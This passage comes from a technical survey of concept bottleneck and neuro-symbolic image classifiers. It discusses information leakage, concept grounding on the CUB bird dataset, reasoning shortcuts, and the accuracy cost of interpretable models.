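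CTL compares how much information the true concepts and the model's scores carry about the label, not whether it is the same information. If "red crown" separates species 1 and 2 from species 3 and 4, but the model's score separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, each gives 1 bit about the species. CTL is then zero, even though the score contains nothing about red crowns. Concept accuracy would reveal this, at 50%. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid the problem by measuring I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the scores add about the label once the true concepts are known. In this example it is 1 bit. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, and compare how well the two predict the label. They tested the measure mainly on artificial data, where it usually followed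 the amount of leakage they had built in.

On CUB with majority-vote labels, however, a model could score perfectly on this second measure even if its concept scores were badly grounded. The full list of 112 true values already identifies the species, so no score can add information about the label, whatever part of the photograph it comes from.

### The case for harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect, because most real concept lists are too incomplete for a model to be accurate without it. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

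- **Sufficiency:** the extra information covers whatever the image reveals about the label that the concepts do not.
- **Localisation:** what the model knows about each concept sits in the part of its representation that an intervention replaces, separate from the extra information.

To encourage both, the training adds a penalty for label errors that remain when every concept is set to its true value. The main example is a model with only 22 of the CUB concepts, plus 500 unnamed units. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM with the same 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections still improved the model with unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that without the penalty, some leaky models almost stopped responding to corrections.

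Both models had linear label predictors, so their weights could be compared. On average, about 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were on the same concepts in both models, compared with about 4.5 for two CBMs from different training runs. The leaky model therefore seems to use the named concepts much as the other one does. But this comparison leaves out the smaller weights, and 500 small terms can together outweigh five large ones.

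The paper also argues that with an incomplete concept list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But a faithful explanation only has to explain the model's output, not the correct answer. If a model without leakage confuses two sparrows because nobody listed the stripe above the eye, its concept scores still fully explain the label it gave, though not the bird's true species. The leaky model's gain of 26 percentage points comes with 500 unnamed numbers.

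How much leakage matters depends on how the model is used. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If information about spread leaks into the score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly erase that information. Localisation is meant to prevent this. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats well-controlled leakage about the label as potentially useful, but leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

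It is hard to tell whether leakage is benign, for example in CEMs, which pass a vector for each concept to the label predictor. Parisini and colleagues found that on CUB, the vector a CEM uses after a correct intervention tends to carry more information about the species than the one it would use after a wrong intervention. An expert's correction can therefore improve the label prediction partly by selecting the more informative vector, so improvement after corrections does not show that the model uses the concept as its name implies.

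### What the CUB labels can support

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) examined both leakage and grounding on CUB, the dataset behind most of the results for CBMs. Each photograph in CUB has its own annotations from one online worker, but most researchers train on Koh's majority vote for the species. The paper first compared these two sets of labels, which agree on only about 82% of the pairs of photograph and concept. Keeping only the annotations that workers were certain about raises agreement to 84% but removes almost half the pairs.

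Some of the disagreements come from hidden body parts or unusual plumage, and others from workers' mistakes. Yet CBMs and CEMs reach about 95% concept accuracy on the majority-vote labels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can only exceed 82% by this much if it predicts what is typical of the species instead of what is visible. This is somewhat too strong, since some of the 18% are the workers' errors, which a model that accurately identified visible features would not repeat. Such a model still could not determine the colour of a hidden leg from the image.

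They then tested how well the concepts alone can identify a species by giving several kinds of classifier the true per-image annotations and no photograph. The best was right 37.5% of the time, far below the 70% or more commonly reported for CBMs. The researchers treat this figure as a reference point rather than a ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and record only yes or no, so a well-grounded model could do better.

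### How much of the label the scores contain

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether models use information outside their concept scores. They trained a linear probe to predict the species from the scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's, repeating this for models trained on each set of labels.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on scores rounded to 0 or 1 | Probe on vectors |
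|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, majority vote | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Joint CBM, majority vote | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Joint CBM, per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

With per-image labels, the CEM is 15 points more accurate than its visible scores can explain, and the probe on its hidden vectors recovers the difference. With majority-vote labels, the gap is 7 points. Part of that gap may come from the probe, because the joint CBM has a gap of almost 4 points even though its label predictor receives only concept scores.

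With per-image labels, rounding the CEM's scores lowers the probe's accuracy by 13 points, a sign that the decimals carried information about the species. With majority-vote labels, rounding barely changes the accuracy, because the rounded list is enough to identify many species.

Next, the researchers limited how much of the photograph each score could depend on. They used networks called BagNets, in which every feature comes from a small square patch, and took the highest value over all patches as the concept score. The photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, so a 33 by 33 patch covers about 2% of the area. All the models in this table learned only the majority-vote concepts, and a linear probe then predicted the species from their scores.

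| Largest area a score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ordinary network) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Restricting the concept scores to patches of 33 by 33 pixels lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. The authors infer that most of the information about species in ordinary concept scores comes from outside the local patch. When they trained the 33-pixel network jointly on concepts and species, species accuracy rose to 55% and concept accuracy fell to 70.6%, so training to predict species distorted the concepts even in a local model.

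Some of the lost accuracy had come from legitimate visual evidence, since a patch that small cannot show the overall shape of a wing or a pattern spread across the back. A BagNet also differs from an ordinary network in more than patch size, and Saralajew and colleagues accept that the experiment does not show exactly how much of the accuracy is due to each cause. They also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the true annotations support. The more direct comparison is with the same network trained on per-image labels, which reached only 25%.

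### Heads in place of wings and tails

Researchers can see where the evidence for a BagNet score lies without a saliency map, because each score comes from one known patch. CUB marks the positions of 15 body parts, such as the beak and tail. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often the patch behind a correct concept score was within 15% of the image width of the matching part.

| Concepts about the | Trained on majority vote | Trained on per-image labels |
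|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With majority-vote labels, the network mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. This shortcut works because the head is a good indicator of the species, which determines every concept label. Per-image labels made the shortcut less useful, and the network relied on it less. Tails and legs remained a problem with both kinds of label, perhaps because they are small and often near the edge of the bird.

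This is much stronger evidence than the early saliency maps, but it applies directly only to networks built from local patches. For other networks, a researcher can hide a body part and see whether the concept score falls. The team did this by blurring the part that each concept refers to. In a CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the concept score fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than after blurring a random area and 0.003 more than after blurring an unrelated part. Yet the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and comparing the concept scores before and after would have given almost no clue why.

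In the 33-pixel network, where scores run from −1 to 1, blurring a part lowered the scores by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. Most of this drop came from the head, where blurring lowered the scores by 0.755 on average, compared with 0.135 for other parts.

Blurring, like all such tests, produces images unlike those the network learned from. A probability that starts very close to 1 may also barely change even when the raw score behind it changes considerably. But other tests give similar results. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) compared the location of each concept's evidence with the marked body parts. Most concepts in standard CBMs failed, although the test relies on Grad-CAM for models that do not produce their own maps. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that models can use evidence from outside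 a concept's region even when the data contain no shortcut that rewards this. According to Saralajew and colleagues' summary of its masking tests on CUB, hiding the relevant region of a photograph changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points.

Poor grounding also undermines corrections. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence of the species. When a person looks at the beak and changes the score, the new score describes the beak, but the predictor still uses it as evidence of the species. The audit did not test interventions, so it is unknown how often this leads to wrong labels.

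### Tying scores to regions

One repair is to make the model produce a map for every concept. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, do this as follows:

1. An image network produces a grid of features, with one vector for each region, and a summary vector for the whole image.
2. A small layer turns each region's vector into one value per concept. The values for "wing" across all regions form the map for "wing".
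3. A further layer combines these maps with the similarity between the summary vector and each concept to produce the concept scores.
4. A linear formula turns the scores into a label. The same weights, applied to the concept maps, give a map for the label.

Besides rewarding correct concepts and labels, the training favours maps in which few concepts are active in any one region.

The main test used RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, in which people had outlined 18 attributes such as horns and tails. SL-CBM predicted 90.2% of the concepts correctly, compared with 85.7% for CSS, the best earlier method tested. The results for location were mixed. SL-CBM scored 16.2% and CSS 17.1% on the usual measure, which divides the overlap between map and outline by the total area the two cover. Zhang and colleagues introduce a second measure, which divides the overlap by the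 area of the map alone, and on it SL-CBM scored 44.6% and CSS 39.3%.

The new measure favours small maps. If an outlined horn covers 40 pixels and the map marks 10 of them and nothing else, the usual score is 25% and the new one is 100%. So SL-CBM's maps stray less outside the right region but do not cover it better. The paper's claim that SL-CBM locates concepts better than the other methods is therefore only partly true. The maps for CSS came from Grad-CAM, so some of the difference may come from the saliency method rather than the models.

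On CUB, SL-CBM had the highest concept accuracy of the three methods compared, at 83.7%, and was the only one whose labels improved when the researchers corrected its concepts. This suggests that its scores match their names more closely than the other methods' scores do. But the paper did not compare the maps with CUB's marked body parts, so it is not known whether SL-CBM also uses a bird's head to predict concepts about its tail.

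The model's design does not guarantee that a concept score depends only on the part it names. The summary vector in step 3 draws on the whole image, and the vector for a single region can too, because the underlying network mixes information between regions before step 2. A map can therefore mark the wing while the value at that spot depends partly on the head. BagNets prevent this, but the head results show that a strictly local score can still come from the wrong place. Of the changes tested in the audit, labelling each photograph separately was the most effective at moving the evidence to the right part. It requires more careful annotation but no new architecture.

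### What is left of the first two premises

The first premise, that the label depends only on the concept scores, is false for concept embedding models (CEMs) and for models with an active side channel. It is true by design in an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM), but it is less informative than it seems, because scores with many decimals can carry information about the label that no concept name describes. Rounding the scores makes the premise more informative, provided the concept labels do not simply encode the class.

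No architecture guarantees the second premise, that a concept score depends on the feature it names. High concept accuracy is weak evidence for it. On CUB with majority-vote labels, a network can achieve high accuracy by recognising the species and inferring the concepts from it. Training on these labels encourages this unusually strongly, so models trained on separately annotated images may depend more on the named features. Each model has to be tested, for instance by hiding the beak and checking whether the "curved beak" score falls.

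## Reasoning shortcuts: correct labels from wrong concepts

DeepProbLog and similar systems learn concepts from labels and hand-written rules, without concept annotations. Correct rules and correct labels don't guarantee that each concept means what its name says, because different meanings can produce the same labels.

### The smallest case

Suppose each image shows two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" if exactly one of them is a 1. Concept A is "the first digit is a 1" and concept B is "the second digit is a 1". The network inverts both concepts, classifying every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

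| True A, B | A, B as the network reads them | Label from that reading | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | no |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | no |

The network predicts all the labels correctly while getting every concept wrong. Training changes the weights only to improve the labels, so it never corrects the concepts. More images would not help, because the table already covers every combination. A saliency map for concept A would not reveal the problem either, because it would correctly highlight the first digit.

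### Counting the wrong meanings

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as any model could but differs from the true concepts. To count shortcuts, they assume that the image determines the true concepts and that the true concepts determine the label. Let g be a list of true concept values, α the mapping from true values to the values the network reports, and β the rule that turns a list of values into a label. A mapping α other than the correct one is a shortcut if

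β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

In the example above, α(A, B) = (1 − A, 1 − B). The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that satisfy the equation, minus one for the correct mapping.

Two yes-or-no concepts give four possible lists of values. A mapping can send each list to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 mappings. Under the rule "exactly one of A and B", the lists (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give "no", so a mapping can send each of them to either one without changing the label. The same holds for the two lists that give "yes". So 2² × 2² = 16 mappings preserve every label, and the 15 that change at least one list are shortcuts. In general, a label that follows from M different lists multiplies the count by M^M. If the network has to process each digit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1 for both digits.

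A review by Marconato and colleagues gives an example with digit addition. The training set has only two sums: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. If the network reads each digit separately, it can read the 4 as any of the ten digits, as long as it reads the 5 as the digit that brings the total to 9. This gives ten options, and there are likewise six for the 3 and the 2. So 60 mappings fit the data, and 59 of them are shortcuts. One reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

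In this case, training on more sums rules out the wrong mappings. Including 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well, which leaves six possible mappings. Also including 5 + 3 = 8 determines 3 and 2, so only the correct mapping remains.

A network that reads both digits together can learn a shortcut even from a complete training set, because it can report 0 and 8 for every pair that adds up to 8. In the 2023 paper, researchers tested this with all 100 pairs of digits on three systems: DeepProbLog; Semantic Loss, which penalises a network during training for breaking the rules; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. They trained each system until they had 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Shortcuts formed in 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. When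 the networks had to read each digit separately, no shortcuts formed in any of the three systems.

The choice of system made little difference because shortcuts come mainly from the rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that shortcuts can arise in any architecture whose rules allow wrong concepts to produce correct labels, at least if training does not measure concept quality.

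### Pedestrians and red lights

If a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, three of the four combinations of these concepts mean "stop" and one means "go". There are therefore 3³ × 1¹ = 27 ways to map the true combinations to predicted ones without changing any label. One of these gets every concept right, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, the network never predicts a pedestrian but predicts a red light whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light, so the car still stops every time it should.

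Suppose a driving model's "red light" concept responds to pedestrians. When the model stops for someone crossing the road, its explanation is "red light", though there may be no traffic light in sight. The explanation is faithful to the step from concepts to label, because the "red light" concept did trigger the rule. Covering the pedestrian would expose the mistake, because the "red light" score would fall.

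Marconato and colleagues then imagine reusing the same concepts in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. The network labels a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on. The new rule is correct, but the network was already confusing pedestrians with red lights. The error had no effect under the old rule because the car had to stop for both. A formal proof that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians would show only that it stops when the network applies the label "pedestrian", not that it stops for people on the road.

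According to the review, shortcuts do no harm if users need only accurate labels that comply with the rules. But people choose these classifiers largely for their explanations, and a shortcut makes the explanations wrong.

The 2023 paper tested concept learning on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions, such as stopping or turning left. DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 71% for the actions but only 39% for the concepts. For some actions, it reported the same concepts whatever was in the scene. The average F1 scores don't show how often it confused pedestrians with red lights.

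### Checking a task before training

Shortcuts depend on the rules and on which combinations appear in the data, so researchers can look for them before training a network. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program for this called countrss. It writes the conditions on α as one logical formula, whose solutions are the mappings that preserve every label, and counts them. For realistic tasks, it estimates the number and assumes that the network processes each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large.

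The program is part of rsbench, a collection of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks with known shortcuts. Most of the tasks include a generator for test images that differ from the training data, and shortcuts do the most damage on such images. After testing neural and neuro-symbolic models, the team called obtaining good concepts a "far-from-solved problem" for both.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether a given set of rules allows any reasoning shortcuts and how much computation it takes to check.

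### When the model also learns the rules

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that learn the step from concepts to label, as most CBMs do. A "joint reasoning shortcut" is a combination of concepts and rules that gives correct labels even though the concepts, the rules or both are wrong. The definition excludes harmless renaming, such as swapping the names of two concepts and adjusting the rule to match.

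Reasoning shortcuts are much more numerous when the model learns the rules than when the rules are fixed. In one task, the model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. A version with only a few different digits has 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

They also prove when a model must learn the right concepts. The theorem has three conditions:

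- **No ambiguity in the data:** the image determines the true concepts, and the true concepts determine the label.
- **No countable shortcuts:** no wrong mapping, or wrong pair of mapping and rule, gives the correct label for all the training data.
- **No gain from hedging:** the label predictor is less confident when it receives a mixture of concept lists with different labels than when it receives one list for certain.

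DeepProbLog meets the last condition on digit sums. If it splits its probability evenly between 0 + 1 and 0 + 2, it gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, which lowers its score. Without this condition, a model might fit the labels by blending several lists, and the count would not include that blend. If all three conditions hold, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and rules, apart from renaming. Real training only approximates a perfect fit, so the theorem is more useful for identifying risky tasks than for certifying a particular model.

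The experimental results are consistent with the theory. The table lists F1 scores for labels first, then concepts. The CBM had no concept annotations, so the researchers matched its concepts to the true ones after training.

| Task | DeepProbLog, given the rule | CBM, learning the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sums (no shortcuts) | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Odd or even sum | 0.99 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.09 |
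| Artificial 3D scenes | 0.99 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.19 |

Another experiment shows that good concepts do not guarantee a good rule. The training data for the odd-or-even task contained every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data by replacing each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtracting the second number from the first. For the missing pairs, this gives −1, which is neither label.

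| What the CBM received besides labels | F1 on familiar pairs | F1 on the missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Practice in predicting labels from true concepts | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept annotations | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

So even a fully annotated CBM can learn a rule that fails on new combinations of concepts. A person might notice the subtraction by reading the label predictor, but only if the predictor is simple enough to read.

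### What the remedies cost and achieve

The table roughly compares remedies using the two-sum example. It shows how many of the 60 mappings remain, including the correct one, when each remedy is applied alone.

| Remedy | What it requires | Mappings left |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate the digits 4 and 3 | Concept annotations | 1 |
| Also predict the product | A second label per image | 4 |
| Also predict whether the first digit is larger | A second label per image | 15 |
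| Reconstruct the image from the concepts | A second network | 36 |

Adding the product leaves four mappings, not just the correct one as the review says, because swapping 4 and 5, 2 and 3, or both pairs changes neither the sum nor the product. Adding the comparison as well would rule out these swaps. Reconstruction prevents the network from giving two different digits the same name, because the name would then not determine which digit to redraw. It does not rule out mappings that only shuffle the names.

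Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies on a harder version of digit addition. The training data contained only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. All the networks read each digit separately. Without any remedy, their F1 scores for the sums were between 85% and 99%. The table shows their F1 scores for the digits. The entropy penalty encourages a network to use all ten digits equally often.

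| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Concept annotations | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Annotations and entropy penalty | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

Reconstruction alone did not help here, and it lowered the label score of the Logic Tensor Networks from 98% to 76%. It is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the network would have to separate pedestrians from the background before redrawing them. Annotations worked well only with the entropy penalty. The researchers suspect that Semantic Loss benefited less because it predicts the label with a separate neural layer, so its predictions are less constrained by the concepts.

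Training on several tasks was the most effective remedy in these experiments. With three pairs of digits, networks that learned only the sums scored 0% on the digits, and networks that learned only the products scored between 38% and 78%. Networks that learned both scored over 98%. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts and separates the ones that the first task confuses, and no such task is obvious for concepts such as pedestrians and red lights.

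On the driving images, concept annotations raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39% to 61% but lowered its action score from 71% to 68%. Poor annotations were part of the problem, especially for left turns. To rule out every shortcut, people may in the worst case have to annotate every combination of concepts, which is about two million combinations for 21 yes-or-no concepts.

Prototypes need far fewer annotations. The network learns to place images of the same concept close together, and gives each new image the label of the nearest annotated example. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image per digit. If the network is told only that two digits add up to 10, nine pairs are possible, and it uses the labelled images to identify the right one. The method assumes that images of a concept look alike, as handwritten digits do. According to the review,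 prototypes have prevented all shortcuts on digits and artificial scenes, but not on the driving images.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, change how the rules connect to the network by encoding rules and constraints in one matrix. They find that this connection strongly influences whether shortcuts form.

The remedies are weaker when the model also learns the rules. On the odd-or-even task, Bortolotti and colleagues found that annotations still improved the concepts, but adding reconstruction or an entropy penalty did not improve them further. Contrastive learning trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones. It stopped the network from merging digits but did not make the concepts more accurate.

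If no remedy removes all the shortcuts, a model can at least indicate which concepts are doubtful. The BEARS method trains several concept predictors, usually five to ten, and rewards them for finding different concepts that all give correct labels. One predictor might read pedestrians as red lights and another might read red lights as pedestrians, while all of them agree on green lights. Averaging their scores gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. The method needs no concept annotations.

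A single ordinary network usually can't express this kind of doubt, because it gives each concept an independent probability. Take the images of a 1 and a 0 under the "exactly one" rule. To represent the ambiguity, a model should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. But independent probabilities of 0.5 for each digit give (1, 1) a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and (1, 1) leads to the wrong label. Training on the labels therefore pushes the network towards one reading, whether or not it is correct.

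Ensembles do not remove the shortcuts, and they take more computation. In a version that also learned the rules, BEARS raised the concept score on the odd-or-even task from 0.07 to 0.30, which is still poor, and lowered the label score on ordinary digit sums from 0.91 to 0.76. BEARS's uncertainty is more useful for deciding what to annotate. Ordinary networks tend to be confident in their wrong concepts, so having people check the concepts they are least certain about can miss the shortcuts. According to the review, annotating the concepts on which the ensemble disagrees fixes the shortcuts with fewer annotations.

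## The cost in accuracy

The fourth premise of the case for concept-based classifiers is that they lose little enough accuracy to be worth using. A radiologist may accept a slightly less accurate model if its reasons can be checked, but not one that misses many more fractures.

### Why a bottleneck can lose accuracy

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts concepts g(x) from the image x, then computes the label f(g(x)) from those concepts alone. A classifier that uses the image directly could compute the same function of x, or a better one. The best label predictor that uses only concepts therefore cannot be more accurate than the best one that uses the image.

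Suppose two equally common species have exactly the same concepts. A predictor that sees only the concepts must give both species the same answer, so it can be right about half of these birds at most. In general, the highest accuracy that the true concepts allow is

Σ P(c) × max over y of P(y | c)

where the sum runs over every combination c of concept values and y is the label. With four equally common species, two of which share all their concepts, this is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example from clothing, where the concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. If the three are equally common, a predictor that knows only "tops" gets a third of them right.

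A concept set is complete if it contains all the information in the image that the label depends on. The highest accuracy possible with a complete set is the same as the highest possible with the image itself.

The argument applies to the best possible predictors, and real ones can behave differently. Concepts can make a label easier to learn from limited data, which may be why Koh's CBMs did slightly better than a standard network on knee x-rays. A model can also exceed the ceiling through leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the size of this excess, so a model that identified 90% of the birds in the four-species example would have a leakage of 15 percentage points.

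### Missing concepts, wrong scores and simple formulas

A bottleneck can lose accuracy because the list lacks a concept, because the model scores the concepts wrongly, or because the label predictor is too simple to combine them correctly. Researchers can separate these losses by comparing four classifiers. The accuracies here are invented.

| Classifier | What it sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible network | Image | 90% |
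| Flexible network | True concepts | 84% |
| Flexible network | Predicted concept scores | 80% |
| Linear formula | Predicted concept scores | 77% |

In this example, missing concepts lower accuracy by 6 points, wrong concept scores by 4 and the simple formula by 3. Correcting every concept score by hand also measures the effect of wrong scores, since any remaining error must have a different cause. The formula can be too simple even when the concepts are complete, as with the linear CBM that failed on digit sums.

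Leakage, where the predicted concept scores carry extra information about the species, can distort the breakdown. A network given these scores can then be more accurate than one given the true concepts, which hides the accuracy lost to missing concepts. On the bird photographs in CUB, for example, classification from the true per-image annotations reached at most 37.5% accuracy, about half of what concept bottleneck models usually achieve.

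Measuring how much accuracy is lost to missing concepts and how much to wrong concept scores requires human annotations of the concepts. Most concept bottleneck models (CBMs) built with vision-language models lack these annotations, so researchers usually report only the total loss in accuracy. They compare the CBM with a classifier that has no bottleneck but uses the same backbone, the pretrained network that supplies the features.

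### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

Rudin's main evidence that accuracy and interpretability need not trade off comes from structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful features. In one of her examples, three if-then rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy significantly.

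Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to that of the best one. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes functions that a simpler function can approximate well, and so probably an interpretable model too, though she accepts that this model may be hard to find. As a rough test for a large set, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data and checking whether they perform about equally well.

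Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, where the same input can lead to different outcomes. For example, two people with the same age and criminal record may behave differently after release. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, so analysts tend to choose simpler ones. A larger share of these simpler models perform about equally well.

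But Rudin points out that computer vision is not noisy in this sense, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. She says that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems, and that extremely complex neural networks currently dominate them. Her theory therefore gives little reason to expect a simple model to match a neural network on photographs.

Koh's two tasks fit this pattern. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis severity, which radiologists can disagree about, but it did in identifying photographed birds, each of which belongs to one species. Two tasks are weak evidence, however, and they differ in other ways, such as the number of classes.

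### What researchers have shown for images

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that there is often no excuse for still using black boxes, because algorithms can now find the Rashomon set. But according to *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), the earlier algorithms all dealt with yes-or-no classification of tabular data. The 2025 paper offers the first method for images, which finds many good models among networks of one interpretable type. This method helps users choose between interpretable models, but it does not show that any of them is as accurate as the best black box.

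Rudin's evidence for images comes from networks of this type. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, a network that selects parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It measures how closely parts of a new image resemble each prototype and uses a weighted sum of the similarities to label the image. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the same network without prototypes. Several ProtoPNets combined are about as accurate as some of the best deep models, but a reader has more prototypes to check.

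This supports her claim that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. But the prototypes have no names, so a reader learns that one bird's head looks like another's but not whether the colour, the shape or the stripe mattered. Saliency maps have the same problem, as noted in premise 6. Whether using named concepts reduces accuracy is a separate question.

### Why accuracy figures need a limit on concepts

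A CBM's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many concepts it uses per decision, because a long list of random words can work as well as a list of sensible phrases. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose the backbone produces d features, and each of k "concepts" is a weighted sum of those features with random weights. Take any linear classifier that works directly on the features, with weights w. The best linear formula over the random concepts approximates its output with an expected squared error of at most

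λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

when k is less than d, and zero otherwise. Here λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. ResNet-50, a common backbone, has 2,048 features. With 1,024 random concepts, the bound is half its value at k = 0, and with 2,048 the formula can reproduce the classifier exactly.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class:

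NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the label predictor) / (number of classes)

If "crow" depends on three concepts and "cardinal" on seven, the NEC for the two classes is 5. To reach a given NEC, they start with a penalty strong enough to leave very few non-zero weights, weaken it step by step until the NEC is about right, then delete the smallest weights to reach it exactly. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5, which a person can easily inspect, and average accuracy over limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

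The table compares their own model, VLG-CBM, with others on ImageNet. The random layer has 4,096 concepts with no meaning.

| Model | ResNet-50, NEC 5 | ResNet-50, average | CLIP ResNet-50, NEC 5 | CLIP ResNet-50, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 73.2% | 74.0% | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 60.3% | 67.9% | 52.9% | 62.2% |
| LaBo | – | – | 24.3% | 45.5% |
| Random layer | 41.5% | 62.0% | 18.0% | 39.6% |

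With ResNet-50, the random layer is 6 points behind Label-free CBM on average but 19 points behind at the strict limit. A low NEC therefore makes it easier to distinguish meaningful concepts from meaningless ones, but it does not guarantee that the concepts are meaningful. On CUB, a random layer with an NEC of 5 identified 68.9% of the birds, compared with 53.5% for Label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. This is probably because the backbone had already learned to separate the 200 species, so even a few random sums of its features contain a lot of information about the species.

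The limit also affects whether a short explanation is faithful. Many papers display only the five concepts that contributed most to a decision. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. The label changed for 49% of the images with Label-free CBM and 81% with LaBo, neither of which had a limit. For these models, the five displayed concepts often could not have produced the decision on their own. With VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5, only 0.1% of the labels changed, as one would expect when there was little to delete.

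### The gap on ImageNet

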